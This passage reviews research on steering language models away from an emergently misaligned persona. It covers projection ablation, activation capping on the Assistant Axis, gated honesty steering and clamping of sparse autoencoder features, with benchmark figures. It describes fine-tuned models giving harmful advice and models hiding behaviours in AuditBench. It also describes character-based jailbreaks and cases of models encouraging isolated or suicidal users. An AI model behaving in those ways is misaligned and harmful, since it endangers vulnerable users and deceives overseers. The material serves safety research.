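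Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, after fine-tuning all its weights on bad medical advice. They computed the direction from the model's own misaligned and aligned answers and collected 800 answers to eight questions under each condition. Projecting the direction out of the band of layers where this worked best cut the misalignment rate by more than half, while projecting out a random direction left the rate at about 22%. Projecting the computed direction out at all layers cut the rate much further but made the text less coherent.

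| Study | Layers edited | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | 18, 24 and 30 | 27.9% | 17.7% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Best band of layers | 21.4% | 9.8% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | All layers | 21.4% | 3.1%, with lower coherence |

We would expect the gap between the last two rows if later layers write the direction back. But the gap is hard to interpret because Drake and Eberstadt report misaligned answers as a share of all answers, including incoherent ones. If only half the answers were coherent, for instance, 3.1% of all answers would be 6.2% of the coherent ones. The result in the best band doesn't have this problem because coherence there matched that of the random control, so it is the stronger evidence that the direction matters, although it comes from a single fine-tuned model.

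The model might lose coherence because zero is the wrong value for the projection, because the edit removes useful information at so many layers, or for both reasons. Repeating the all-layer edit with the projection set to its ordinary average instead of zero would help separate these explanations. The edit's effect on general knowledge is also unknown, because a coherence score does not measure it.

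Projecting out Nadaf's persona directions may also make the model less helpful. They have an average cosine similarity of 0.565 with Lu and colleagues' Assistant direction, which tracks the model's default helpful character, so removing them removes part of that direction too. When Nadaf first made the persona directions perpendicular to the Assistant direction, projecting them out during fine-tuning still prevented misalignment, so the edit doesn't depend on the overlap. Removing the overlap first could reduce the damage to helpfulness in a running model, but this hasn't been tested.

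### Projecting during training

Nadaf got a much stronger result by applying the same projection throughout fine-tuning and switching it off before the test. A model fine-tuned without the projection gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. With the projection, the rate was 0.0%, and average coherence rose from 86 to 96. Removing a random set of directions instead left the rate at 27.5%.

The projection also stopped the model from giving the reckless financial advice that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. That is welcome, but it leaves open whether the projection removed misalignment or the ability to portray a bad character at all, which would matter to a novelist using the model.

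Drake and Eberstadt also projected out a persona direction while training a model to write insecure code. This reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, while projecting out a random direction reduced them to 4.4%. Of the model's coherent code, 8.0% was insecure, compared with 10.4% under the random control, so it still learned much of the narrow skill.

Subtraction can have the reverse effect when applied during training. Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, and the misalignment rate rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. Steering with random directions of the same length gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%. Their explanation is that the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, compensates for the subtraction by learning to write more of the persona, and this surplus remains once the steering stops. Projection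 leaves less room for this because it removes the direction however much of it the weights write. But the two experiments used different models and fine-tuning methods, and nobody has established that the difference between subtraction and projection explains the opposite results.

Projection could also be made permanent by building it into the weights, which would avoid running an edit on every token. Nadaf tried this by projecting the persona directions out of weights that write to the residual stream. Nadaf then checked whether the persona was gone by injecting the persona direction at increasing strengths. The edited model began to favour misaligned answers at the same strength as the unedited one. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of what they captured lay inside the space the edit was meant to clear. Nadaf tested only one way of translating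 the directions into weights, so another might work better.

### When several directions carry the trait

The projection removes all of the misalignment when applied during training but only about a third of it when applied afterwards. Nadaf suggests that a trained model may also express the persona through other routes, or that the projection may be weaker on a finished model. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Since the projection covers only three layers, later layers could also be restoring some of what it removes.

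One of Nadaf's results is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning can produce misalignment through routes other than the ablated direction. The same edit removed only part of the misalignment produced by fine-tuning, but in a model made misaligned by a single steering direction, it left no misaligned answers among 2,800.

Other directions that carry the trait are a problem because projecting out *v* removes only the part of them that lies along *v*. If a second direction *w* has a cosine similarity of *c* with *v*, the projection leaves √(1 − *c*²) of its length. At a similarity of 0.57, 82% of the length remains, and the similarity has to reach about 0.87 before the projection removes half of it. Two directions can therefore look clearly related and still need separate edits.

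Drake and Eberstadt compared the misalignment directions of models trained on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The finance and sports directions had a similarity of 0.57, but much of this came from a few directions in which all text varies strongly. After correcting for these, the similarity was 0.04. The highest corrected value was 0.27, between code and medicine, and the other pairs lay between 0.03 and 0.12. Directions from repeated training runs on code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise in the estimates does not explain the low values. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also reports low similarity between the misalignment directions of different subject areas, at every layer.

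Drake and Eberstadt projected the direction from the insecure-code model out of the medical model, but the medical model remained misaligned, which is consistent with the geometry. A developer who extracts a direction from one misaligned model can't assume that it will work on another, even if both models give similar answers.

The trait may also have several parts within a single model. Vetter and colleagues found that misalignment training strengthened several kinds of sparse autoencoder features. Some respond to requests to bypass a model's restrictions, and others to sarcasm, manipulation or role-play. Removing a direction for manipulation could leave the model still contemptuous or willing to play a villain.

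Nadaf's measurements suggest more overlap between subjects. The persona directions for four subject areas overlapped at 0.51, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the method, since Nadaf held the response fixed and changed only the described speaker, while Drake and Eberstadt used the answers of models trained on different subjects. Drake and Eberstadt's correction also removes overlap that Nadaf's figure may include. Both sets of results are compatible with a shared core plus parts specific to each subject, but they imply different sizes for the core.

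The natural remedy is to remove several directions together. If *v₁* to *vₖ* all have length one and lie at right angles to each other, the edit subtracts the component along each:

*h′ = h − (h · v₁)v₁ − … − (h · vₖ)vₖ*

If two directions aren't perpendicular, removing the second puts back some of the first, so the experimenter must first convert them into a perpendicular set that spans the same space. Nadaf's edit uses such a set. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), which is about erasing knowledge from a model's weights, similarly extends ablation from one direction to a set of directions for each layer.

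Each additional direction projected out also removes something from the model's activations on ordinary text and needs its own neutral value, so side effects can grow as suppression increases. Removing more directions doesn't guarantee success either. Nadaf removed up to four at each edited layer, and nearly two thirds of the misaligned answers remained.

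## Clamping the projection to a limit or a target

Subtraction and projection ablation both change ordinary tokens along with misaligned ones. A ceiling avoids most of that. The experimenter sets a limit *t* on the projection, and the edit acts only on tokens that exceed it:

*h′ = h − max(p − t, 0)v*

Clamping to an upper limit lowers any projection above the limit to the limit and leaves the others unchanged. With a limit of 3, the example tokens' projections of 9, 3 and 1 become 3, 3 and 1, so only the misaligned token changes.

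### Ceilings, floors and where to put them

When the direction points towards a wanted character, the limit has to be a floor. Write *u* for the wanted direction and *τ* for the lowest projection allowed onto it:

*h′ = h − min(h · u − τ, 0)u*

Lu and colleagues write their edit in this form. Replacing *u* with −*v* and *τ* with −*t* turns it back into the ceiling formula. In the example, the tokens have projections of −9, −3 and −1 onto the wanted direction. A floor of −3 raises the −9 to −3 and leaves the other two unchanged.

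The equivalence is only geometrical, though. A floor limits movement away from a helpful character, which isn't necessarily movement towards a malicious one.

A ceiling needs no steering coefficient, but the experimenter must still choose the limit *t*. This is easier than choosing a coefficient in one respect, because the experimenter can set it directly from measurements, for instance at the level that 95% of ordinary tokens stay below. A ceiling also works whether or not a projection of zero is neutral. If every projection in the example were 18 higher, a ceiling of 21 would have the same effect as a ceiling of 3 does now.

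Choosing the ceiling still involves a trade-off. A ceiling of 6 leaves the misaligned token far outside the ordinary range, while a ceiling of 2 starts to change ordinary tokens, giving projections of 2, 2 and 1. A ceiling of 0 sets the projections of all three of these tokens to 0, as ablation does.

Even a well-placed ceiling has two weaknesses. It lowers a misaligned token's projection only to the top of the ordinary range. If every token in an answer started at 9, the ceiling would lower them all to 3, while ordinary text averages 2. It also leaves a misaligned token unchanged if its projection is already within the ordinary range, as some are for honesty.

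### The Assistant Axis

The most developed version of this edit is activation capping, which Lu and colleagues apply to a direction they call the Assistant Axis. To find it, they had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters, such as editors and ghosts. Each character answered 240 questions under five system prompts, giving 1,200 responses per character, and a judge model filtered out those that didn't express the role. At each layer, the axis runs from the average activation for the fully played characters to the average activation for the model's default answers to the same questions.

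The Assistant Axis seems to reflect something the models already represent. Lu and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the characters' vectors vary most. The leading direction had evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. Its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models, although nothing in the analysis marked which character was the default.

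Models also move along the axis without a jailbreak attempt. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations in each of four areas, with another model playing the user for up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their default in coding and writing help, but drifted towards the other end in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message predicted the next response's position on the axis fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction). A conditional edit suits this pattern because it would do little during coding help and start to act as a conversation drifts.

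But distance from the Assistant only partly predicts harmful behavior. In another test, the first turn of a conversation gave the model a character to play and the second made a harmful request. The projection in the first turn correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers in the second. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the result depended on the character. *Angel* and *demon* lie at a similar distance from the Assistant, yet the model was more harmful as a demon.

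A floor on this axis therefore restrains harmless characters as well as harmful ones. It also has no effect if a model does harm while keeping its usual helpful manner.

### Setting the cap

To choose a floor, Lu and colleagues looked at the distribution of projections for 912,000 responses from models acting as the default Assistant and as other characters. They tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best trade-off between preventing harm and preserving ability.

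They add that the average Assistant response lies at roughly the 25th percentile, which seems to conflict with the rest of the paper. The default Assistant is near the high end of the axis, and most of the characters are below it, so its average should fall at a high percentile. They may have counted percentiles from the Assistant's end, but they don't say so.

The two readings imply different edits. If the floor is at the Assistant's average, about half of ordinary Assistant responses fall below it, and the edit raises their projections slightly. This corresponds to a ceiling of 2 in the three-token example. If the floor is well below the Assistant's average, the edit leaves nearly all ordinary responses alone, which is closer to the ceiling of 3. A developer reproducing the method would be safer measuring the Assistant's projections and setting the floor relative to them.

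Lu and colleagues also found that capping had useful effects only when they applied it to multiple layers at once, each with its own axis. They tried bands of 4, 8 and 16 layers in Qwen and 8, 16 and 24 in Llama, centred at various depths.

| Model | Layers capped | Share of all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 46 to 53 of 64 | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 to 71 of 80 | 20% |

Researchers probably repeat the clamp across layers because, as with ablation, later layers can add the persona back. Capping is especially exposed to this because it leaves a capped token's projection exactly at the limit, where even a small addition can push it over. As with ablation, the repeated edits don't accumulate.

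The best bands lie about three quarters of the way through each model. An edit this late can't undo effects that earlier layers have already written into other directions, which could partly explain why capping leaves a good deal of harmful behaviour in place.

### What capping did to harmful answers

Lu and colleagues report capping results for Qwen and Llama, with the edit applied to every token. The 1,100 harmful prompts each paired a system prompt with a question and came from a published jailbreak collection covering 44 kinds of harm. Each system prompt assigned the model a character likely to comply, such as an embittered tutor who helps students cheat. A judge model classified the answers as harmful or not. On a sample of 200 answers, its labels matched a human rater's 91.6% of the time.

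The tests for loss of ability used 541 instruction-following problems from IFEval, 1,400 questions from MMLU Pro, 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8k and 171 emotional intelligence problems from EQ-Bench. The best settings reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% with no measured loss of ability. Some settings slightly improved the benchmark scores.

The 60% reduction is relative, so capping at this strength would still leave roughly 26% to 35% of the answers harmful, based on the unsteered rates given earlier. That is far more than when the models receive the questions without a jailbreak.

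Lu and colleagues appear to have chosen the settings on the same prompts and benchmarks they use to report results. They describe no held-out set, and they picked the best combination from a grid of four thresholds, three band widths and several depths. Picking the best of many noisy results makes it look somewhat better than it is.

For the harmful answers, this bias is probably small. With 1,100 independent prompts and a rate near 30%, the standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points. The prompts aren't fully independent, because many share a kind of harm, but chance variation this small can't explain most of a 60% cut. A more serious question is how well the settings would work against other attacks. All the jailbreaks assign the model a character, and the axis was built by comparing assigned characters with the default, so these jailbreaks are close to the most favourable test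 for the method. An attack that doesn't change the character might not move the projection at all.

The finding that the model lost no ability is less secure. To compare settings, Lu and colleagues added up the percentage changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another. The 171 emotional intelligence problems also counted as much as the 1,400 knowledge questions. Choosing a setting for its good total favours those that scored well by luck, which may explain some of the slight improvements. The data rule out a collapse like the one strong subtraction causes, but not a loss of a point or so.

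The main experiments also don't compare capping with ordinary additive steering at equal suppression, a comparison that developers would want. Lu and colleagues steered the models towards the Assistant by adding a multiple of the axis at a middle layer, which significantly reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks from the same collection. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but redirected it towards something harmless. However, they ran the four ability benchmarks on capping, not addition. Their results therefore show that capping can reduce harm with little loss of ability, but not that it preserves ability better than addition does.

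### Replayed conversations

The only separate check on the chosen settings used four longer conversations. Lu and colleagues recorded each one without steering, then replayed the same user messages with the cap on.

In the first, a jailbreak tells Qwen to act as a broker of inside information. The unsteered model gives unethical advice, and its projection drops far from the Assistant. The projection recovers when the user asks ordinary how-to questions, and by the end of the conversation Qwen refuses a request about fake passports in half of the runs. With the cap on, the projection doesn't drop, and Qwen refuses the harmful requests or suggests ethical alternatives. It still plays the broker, so the cap evidently doesn't make role-play impossible, at least for this character.

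The other three conversations contain no jailbreak. In one, a user becomes convinced that they are awakening a conscious AI and mentions that their family is worried. Without steering, Qwen calls the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The capped model hedges about AI consciousness and nudges the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, Qwen promises exclusive companionship to a user who is cutting off other people, while the capped version offers support and gently suggests contact with others. In the last, a distressed user tells Llama that they want to leave the world behind, and Llama endorses the idea, whereas the capped model treats the messages as signs of serious distress.

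These cases matter because subtle encouragement of a vulnerable user is hard to capture in a jailbreak benchmark. They are also hand-picked, and a replay can't show how a conversation would have gone. The later user messages are replies to the unsteered model, so a person talking to the capped model might have calmed down earlier or pushed harder.

In all of these tests, the context draws the model out of character. Fine-tuning may be a harder case. Manifund's *assistant axis detection of persona drift in conditionally misaligned models* is a funding proposal to cap models that misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Based on preliminary experiments, the applicants expect the edit to fail. A proposal is weak evidence, but the expectation is plausible. If fine-tuning changes what the model does without changing how much it resembles its usual character, its projection can stay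 above the floor.

### Acting only beyond a learned boundary

A ceiling determines both which tokens to edit and where to move them. Herbster and colleagues make these two decisions separately. They get their direction from a logistic regression classifier, which also gives a boundary *m*, the projection at which the classifier assigns equal probability to the two kinds of response. Both of their methods leave tokens on the good side of the boundary unchanged, but they edit the rest differently.

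Steer-to-Target-Projection, the target method, moves every token beyond the boundary to the same value *s*. With *v* pointing towards the unwanted persona:

*g(p) = s if p > m, and g(p) = p otherwise*

The target is the average projection of good responses, shifted *α* standard deviations in the good direction. When *α* is zero, the target is the average itself.

Steer-to-Mirror-Projection, the mirror method, reflects the token across the boundary:

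*g(p) = p − 2α(p − m) if p > m, and g(p) = p otherwise*

At *α* = 1 the reflection is exact, and a token that was 2 units on the bad side ends up 2 units on the good side. Larger values of *α* push it further.

Suppose the boundary lies at 5.5, halfway between the misaligned average of 9 and the ordinary average of 2. A fourth token at 6, just past the boundary, shows how the methods differ.

| Edit | Token at 9 | Token at 6 | Token at 3 | Token at 1 |
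|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Target of 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Mirror, *α* = 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

All three methods leave the ordinary tokens unchanged. The target method treats the borderline token like the clearly misaligned one, so a tiny difference in projection can determine whether a token moves a long way or not at all. The mirror method avoids this jump because its correction grows with the distance from the boundary, but it hardly changes a token that is only slightly misaligned.

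Both methods act as a ceiling at their mildest settings. If the target equals the boundary, or if *α* is one half in the mirror method, every token beyond the boundary moves exactly to it. Herbster and colleagues didn't test that case. They started the mirror method at *α* = 1 and the target method at the average of the good responses, and they preferred far stronger settings.

For honesty in Llama, they chose *α* = 4 for the mirror method, which puts a token seven times as far on the good side as it was on the bad side. The example token moves from 9 to −19. For the target method they chose *α* = 36, which sets the target 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest response. These are standard deviations of whole-response averages, which vary less than single tokens do, but the target is still far outside the range of normal honest answers. If the standard deviation in the example were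 0.5, the target would be −16.

So the gated methods can overshoot too, but the gate protects ordinary text. In practice the responses moved much less than these figures suggest. Herbster and colleagues measured how far the first 50 tokens of each response were from the average good response. For honesty, the distance under the two gated methods was about a third of that under fixed steering, and for compassion it was smaller by orders of magnitude. Presumably most tokens were already on the good side of the boundary and needed no edit.

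The large settings may also explain why one layer is enough for these methods. Herbster and colleagues edit Llama at layer 26 for honesty and layer 29 for compassion, while activation capping needed 16 layers of the same model. A token moved far past the boundary can drift back somewhat as later layers write to the residual stream without crossing it again, but a capped token sits right at the boundary, so any drift back crosses it. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and the two studies also use different directions and depths.

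How well the gate protects neutral text depends on where that text falls relative to the honesty boundary. The classifier learns to separate honest answers from dishonest ones, and an arithmetic question is neither. In Llama, tokens from ordinary benchmark questions lie close to the boundary or on its dishonest side, so the gate often opens for harmless text. The target method then moves those tokens a long way, and it lowered Llama's MMLU score by about 16 points. The mirror method barely moves tokens near the boundary and lowered the score by about 3 points. Calibrating the boundary on neutral text as well might avoid the problem. Activation capping does something similar when it sets its floor from a broad set of responses.

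### Steering an emergently misaligned model towards honesty

Herbster and colleagues also tried both gated methods on a model with misalignment in its weights, the version of Llama-3.3-70B that they had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. They reused the honesty direction they had extracted from the model before this fine-tuning, instead of using a direction for misalignment.

The evaluation covered the rate of misaligned answers, the average alignment score and honesty. The honesty test was MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt pressures it to lie.

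| Model | Misaligned answers | Average alignment | MASK honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned reference | 0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| Fine-tuned, unsteered | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| Fine-tuned, target method | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuned, mirror method | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

The target method cut misaligned answers by about 40%, and the mirror method cut them by about half. The average alignment score regained only about 29% of what it had lost in fine-tuning, but honesty rose well above its original level.

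This gap makes sense because honesty and harmlessness are different traits. A model can sincerely state that robbing a bank is a quick way to make money, so steering it towards honesty would stop it from deceiving the user but leave much of its bad advice in place. The partial recovery is therefore a poor guide to how well the same methods could work with a direction for the misaligned persona itself.

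The honesty scores also suggest that the edit does more than reverse the fine-tuning. On the original Llama model, the same two gated methods had raised MASK honesty from 53.6% to 81.2% and 75.5%. The fine-tuned model started lower but reached almost the same levels, so the steered score seems to depend more on where the edit puts the projection than on where the model began. Fixed steering scored 77.1% on the original model, between the two gated methods, so the gate had no clear advantage in reducing dishonesty there.

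Herbster and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment does not rotate the honesty direction. Their evidence shows only that the old direction still works, which could be true if it overlaps substantially with the direction the fine-tuned model now uses. Extracting a new honesty direction from the fine-tuned model and comparing the two would settle whether the direction rotated. The result is still useful, because a developer could extract a direction from a trusted model and apply it to later versions that may have gone wrong. It also contrasts with Drake and Eberstadt's finding that a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned model failed on another. A direction taken from the original model may transfer better than one taken from another fine-tuned version, though the two studies also examined different traits.

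The test has no fixed-coefficient condition, so we can't tell whether the gate helped against emergent misalignment. Herbster and colleagues report no coherence or capability scores for the steered misaligned model, and they don't restate the steering strength. If their misalignment rate excludes incoherent answers, as is usual, some of the fall could come from steering making answers incoherent. The rise in average alignment is evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out.

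A second test on fine-tuned weights gave a clearer result. AuditBench trains models to have a hidden behaviour that they won't admit to, then asks an investigating model to discover it. The investigator found the behaviour in 42% to 44% of cases without steering, and in 83% to 91% when it could steer the target towards honesty with either gated method. Honesty is the relevant trait because success depends on the target admitting what it does.

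Results from a game based on deception are harder to interpret. In *Among Us*, two impostors must lie to the rest of the crew to win. Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors, and the crew's win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and 80% with the mirror method. They left out fixed steering because an impostor that has lost general ability also loses games, and they say the gated methods cause no measurable capability loss. But in their own benchmarks, the target method reduced Llama's abilities when steering for honesty. Some of the rise to 95% may therefore come from the impostors playing worse, so the mirror method's 80% is the better estimate of the effect of honesty alone.

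## Clamping a sparse autoencoder feature

The ceilings and gates above act on a direction along which every token has some projection, so they depend on where ordinary text falls along it, which was a problem for honesty in Llama. Clamping a sparse autoencoder feature means setting it to a chosen value. In principle, this avoids the problem because only a few features are active on any one token, so a given feature is usually zero.

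### Encoding, decoding and the leftover error

The encoder converts a token's vector *h* into feature activations. For each feature, it takes the dot product of *h* with an encoder vector *w*, adds a constant *β*, and applies a function *σ* that sets weak results to zero:

*z = σ(w · h + β)*

Sparse autoencoders differ in which activations they treat as weak and set to zero. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, use autoencoders that set any activation below a threshold to zero. Wang and colleagues trained one for GPT-4o that has 2.1 million features and keeps only the 64 strongest on each token.

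The decoder works in the other direction. Each feature has a decoder vector *d*, and the decoder adds these vectors together in proportion to the activations, plus a constant vector *b*:

*ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + b*

Training pushes *ĥ* towards *h*, but the match is never exact. The difference, *e = h − ĥ*, is the reconstruction error. If an experimenter changed one feature's activation and passed the decoder's output straight to the next layer, every token would lose its *e*, including tokens on which the feature was inactive. Any drop in coherence might then come from the autoencoder instead of the edit, so experimenters add *e* back to the decoder's output.

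Now let the experimenter change one feature's activation from *z* to *c*. The decoder's output changes by *(c − z)d*, and adding the error back gives:

*h′ = ĥ + (c − z)d + e = h + (c − z)d*

All the other features cancel out, so the experimenter only needs to find *z* for the one feature and doesn't have to run the decoder. If the autoencoder applies a threshold to each feature, this takes one dot product per token. If it keeps only the strongest features, the experimenter has to compute all of them to know whether this one is among them, as Wu and colleagues point out. Adding a multiple of *d* doesn't require an encoder, which may be one reason many researchers steer that way.

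### Active and silent tokens

The table shows how far each edit moves two tokens along the decoder vector of an example feature. The vector has length one, and the feature's activation is 6 on one token and 0 on the other.

| Edit | Active token (*z* = 6) | Silent token (*z* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Clamp to −4 | −10 | −4 |
| Clamp to 2 | −4 | +2 |
| Subtract 6 | −6 | −6 |

Clamping to zero removes the feature where it is active and does nothing elsewhere. Clamping to a negative value does the same and then subtracts a fixed amount from every token, so it overshoots as ordinary subtraction does. It also sets the feature to a value the encoder never produces, since feature activations are never negative.

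Clamping a feature to a small positive value adds some of the persona to every token where the feature was inactive. An experimenter who wants to weaken the feature without removing it should instead set a ceiling, which would move the active token by −4 and leave the inactive one unchanged. A clamp and a ceiling have the same effect at zero.

### Why the result differs from projection ablation

Projection ablation also removes a component along a single vector, but there the dot product with that vector determines how much to remove. Here the encoder's output does. The two amounts differ because a token's projection onto *d* includes more than the feature itself. With *d* of length one:

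*h · d = z + (contributions from other features, the constant b and the error e)*

Clamping to zero removes only *z*. In the three-token example, suppose the feature contributes 6 of the misaligned token's projection of 9 and is inactive on the two ordinary tokens. Clamping changes the projections from 9, 3 and 1 to 3, 3 and 1, whereas ablation changes all three to 0. Clamping therefore keeps the ordinary offset, which made zero a questionable target for ablation.

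This selectivity depends on the encoder detecting the feature correctly. If the feature's pre-activation on a misaligned token is just under the threshold, or ranks 65th when the autoencoder keeps only the top 64, its activation is zero and the clamp does nothing. The clamp also doesn't change any part of the persona in the reconstruction error.

Clamping a feature to zero may not remove it completely, even when measured with the same encoder. The encoder's result before thresholding falls from *z* to *z(1 − w · d)*. If *w · d* is 0.8, an activation of 6 falls to 1.2, and the feature is still active unless the threshold is higher than that. Ablation leaves no remainder because it measures and removes along the same vector.

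### Adding and clamping in AxBench

Wu and colleagues ran a large comparison of the two ways of steering with a feature. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, published autoencoders for two layers of each, and 500 concepts per layer. They steered the model towards each concept while it answered ten ordinary instructions. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that fails on any one scores close to zero. They used half of the instructions to choose the best steering strength for each concept and the other half to score it.

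They also tried minimum clamping, which raises the feature to the target value if it is lower and otherwise leaves it alone.

| Edit | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Clamping | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.120 |
| Minimum clamping | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.123 | 0.090 |

Clamping did worse than addition at every layer. Wu and colleagues report averages of 0.165 for addition and 0.088 for clamping, although the four clamping scores in the table average 0.093. Clamping scored about twice as high on the larger model as on the smaller one, while addition scored about the same on both. At layer 31 of the larger model, clamping matched or beat addition on almost half of the concepts. Minimum clamping made no significant difference.

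The size of the gap is odd, because clamping an inactive feature to *c* is the same edit as adding *cd*. The gap must therefore come from tokens where the feature is already active, or from the implementation. Once the model starts writing about a concept, the feature becomes active on its own. Addition then raises the activation above *c*, while clamping holds it at *c*. Tuning the strength separately for each method should offset some of that difference. The implementation could also contribute, because the printed clamping formula leaves out the encoder's constant and threshold. If the code does the same, *z* is rarely exactly zero, and clamping shifts the tokens where the feature should be inactive by amounts that vary from token to token.

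All of these scores are also low compared with the 0.894 scored by a prompt that asked for the concept. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to the automatically written feature labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. So they compared two methods that both worked badly, using features that nobody had tested for their effect on behaviour.

AxBench tested adding concepts, so it is only indirect evidence about suppressing them. Its lowest clamping target was 0.4 times the feature's maximum activation, so it never tested clamping to zero. The main appeal of clamping to zero is that it doesn't change tokens where the feature is inactive, and AxBench couldn't measure this because it raised the feature on every token.

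### Steering GPT-4o away from its toxic persona

In the best-known work on misaligned-persona features, Wang and colleagues used addition rather than clamping. They added a multiple of the feature's decoder vector to the activations at every token in the middle layer of GPT-4o. To suppress the feature, they used a negative multiple, which subtracts a fixed amount along *d* whether or not the feature is active.

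To choose the features, the researchers took the 1,000 whose average activation had risen most across nine misaligned models. They steered the original model towards each one at a strength of 0.4, measured in multiples of the typical vector length. They then took the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, tested them at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, and kept the best ten.

For suppression, Wang and colleagues tried strengths from −0.05 to −0.75 on the misaligned models, with their usual 10% limit on incoherent answers. All ten features could reduce misalignment at negative strengths, and they worked across several misaligned models. The researchers plot the size of the reductions. The 10% limit gives little information about how much damage a given amount of suppression causes. Gibberish should have had little effect on the misalignment scores, because the researchers replaced incoherent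 answers with new samples before scoring.

They measured the toxic persona feature on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions. It activated most strongly on jailbreaks that describe a character for the model to play, and barely activated on ordinary instructions. Its peak activation separated character-based jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Clamping the feature to zero should therefore leave most everyday requests almost unaffected, which subtraction at the same layer cannot do.

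Clamping would still affect some legitimate text. In web documents, the feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chat data it also responds to passages that users have flagged as offensive. A novelist writing a villain or a moderator reviewing abuse might notice the clamp's effects. The feature also stays active over long stretches of text, and its highest activations often fall on words with no obvious connection to the persona, so an experimenter can't predict from reading the text which tokens a clamp will change.

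Clamping a single feature may not be enough to remove an unwanted persona. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it recommend illegal acts but did not make it less factual, whereas steering towards a feature for sarcasm and satire made it give false answers. No fine-tuned model showed the same mix of bad behaviour as steering with any one feature produced. The active features also depended on the training data. Obviously wrong advice strengthened features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice strengthened one for understatement. If a developer clamped only the toxic persona feature, the model could stop suggesting bank robbery but still give bad medical advice.

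### Suppression in open models

Vetter and colleagues measured suppression, again using addition at every token. They fine-tuned four open models on bad medical, legal and security advice, which produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. In Gemma 2 9B, subtracting one feature, which they labelled "Megalomaniacal Declarations", reduced the rate from 27.5%, 16.7% and 18.8% to about 1% for all three kinds of advice. The misaligned versions of that model gave incoherent answers 7% to 15% of the time before steering, so the side effects of steering should be measured against that baseline.

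A feature that causes misalignment when raised doesn't necessarily suppress it when lowered. The features that most strongly induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to suppress it across all three subjects. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when the feature matches what is driving the misalignment in that model. This is a reason to test candidate features on the misaligned model itself.

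They also ran a control for the choice of features, though only for inducing misalignment. They steered three of the models towards 50 features each, chosen at random from the 200 that fine-tuning had strengthened most. The random features produced coherent misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features picked based on their descriptions. Only a fifth of the picked features induced misalignment.

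Raising safety-related features that the fine-tuning had weakened worked about as well as lowering the harmful ones. Clamping a feature to zero cannot raise it, so the equivalent edit would be minimum clamping, which keeps the weakened feature's activation from falling below a set value.

These results don't show whether clamping to zero would suppress misalignment as well as subtraction does. Subtraction can push a token well past the point where the feature is gone, and the benefit might come from that extra push. If so, clamping to zero would change ordinary text less but would also suppress less misalignment. Clamping to a negative value would restore the extra push, but it would again change tokens where the feature is inactive.

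### Choosing features and blocking some of them

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use persona features during training rather than at run time. They penalise the model for strengthening chosen features while it learns from bad advice, and the finished model runs without any edit. Their results don't measure how well run-time clamping works, but they suggest that success depends heavily on choosing the right features and enough of them.

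The researchers worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an autoencoder for layer 20 of its 32 layers. To choose features, they compared the original model with a version fine-tuned on bad financial advice. They took the 250 features that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most, and steered both models with each one. They were looking for features that induced misalignment in the original model and reduced it in the fine-tuned one. About 80 features went on to a second round, where the researchers found the strongest setting for each that kept incoherent answers to 10%, then selected the best 20 features.

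The screening step used a strength of −0.4 to reduce misalignment. The typical vector at that layer has a length of about 14.9, so the edit subtracted about 6 along the feature's direction at every token, however active the feature was. A feature can pass this test even if its activation is much smaller than 6, in which case clamping it to zero would have a much weaker effect.

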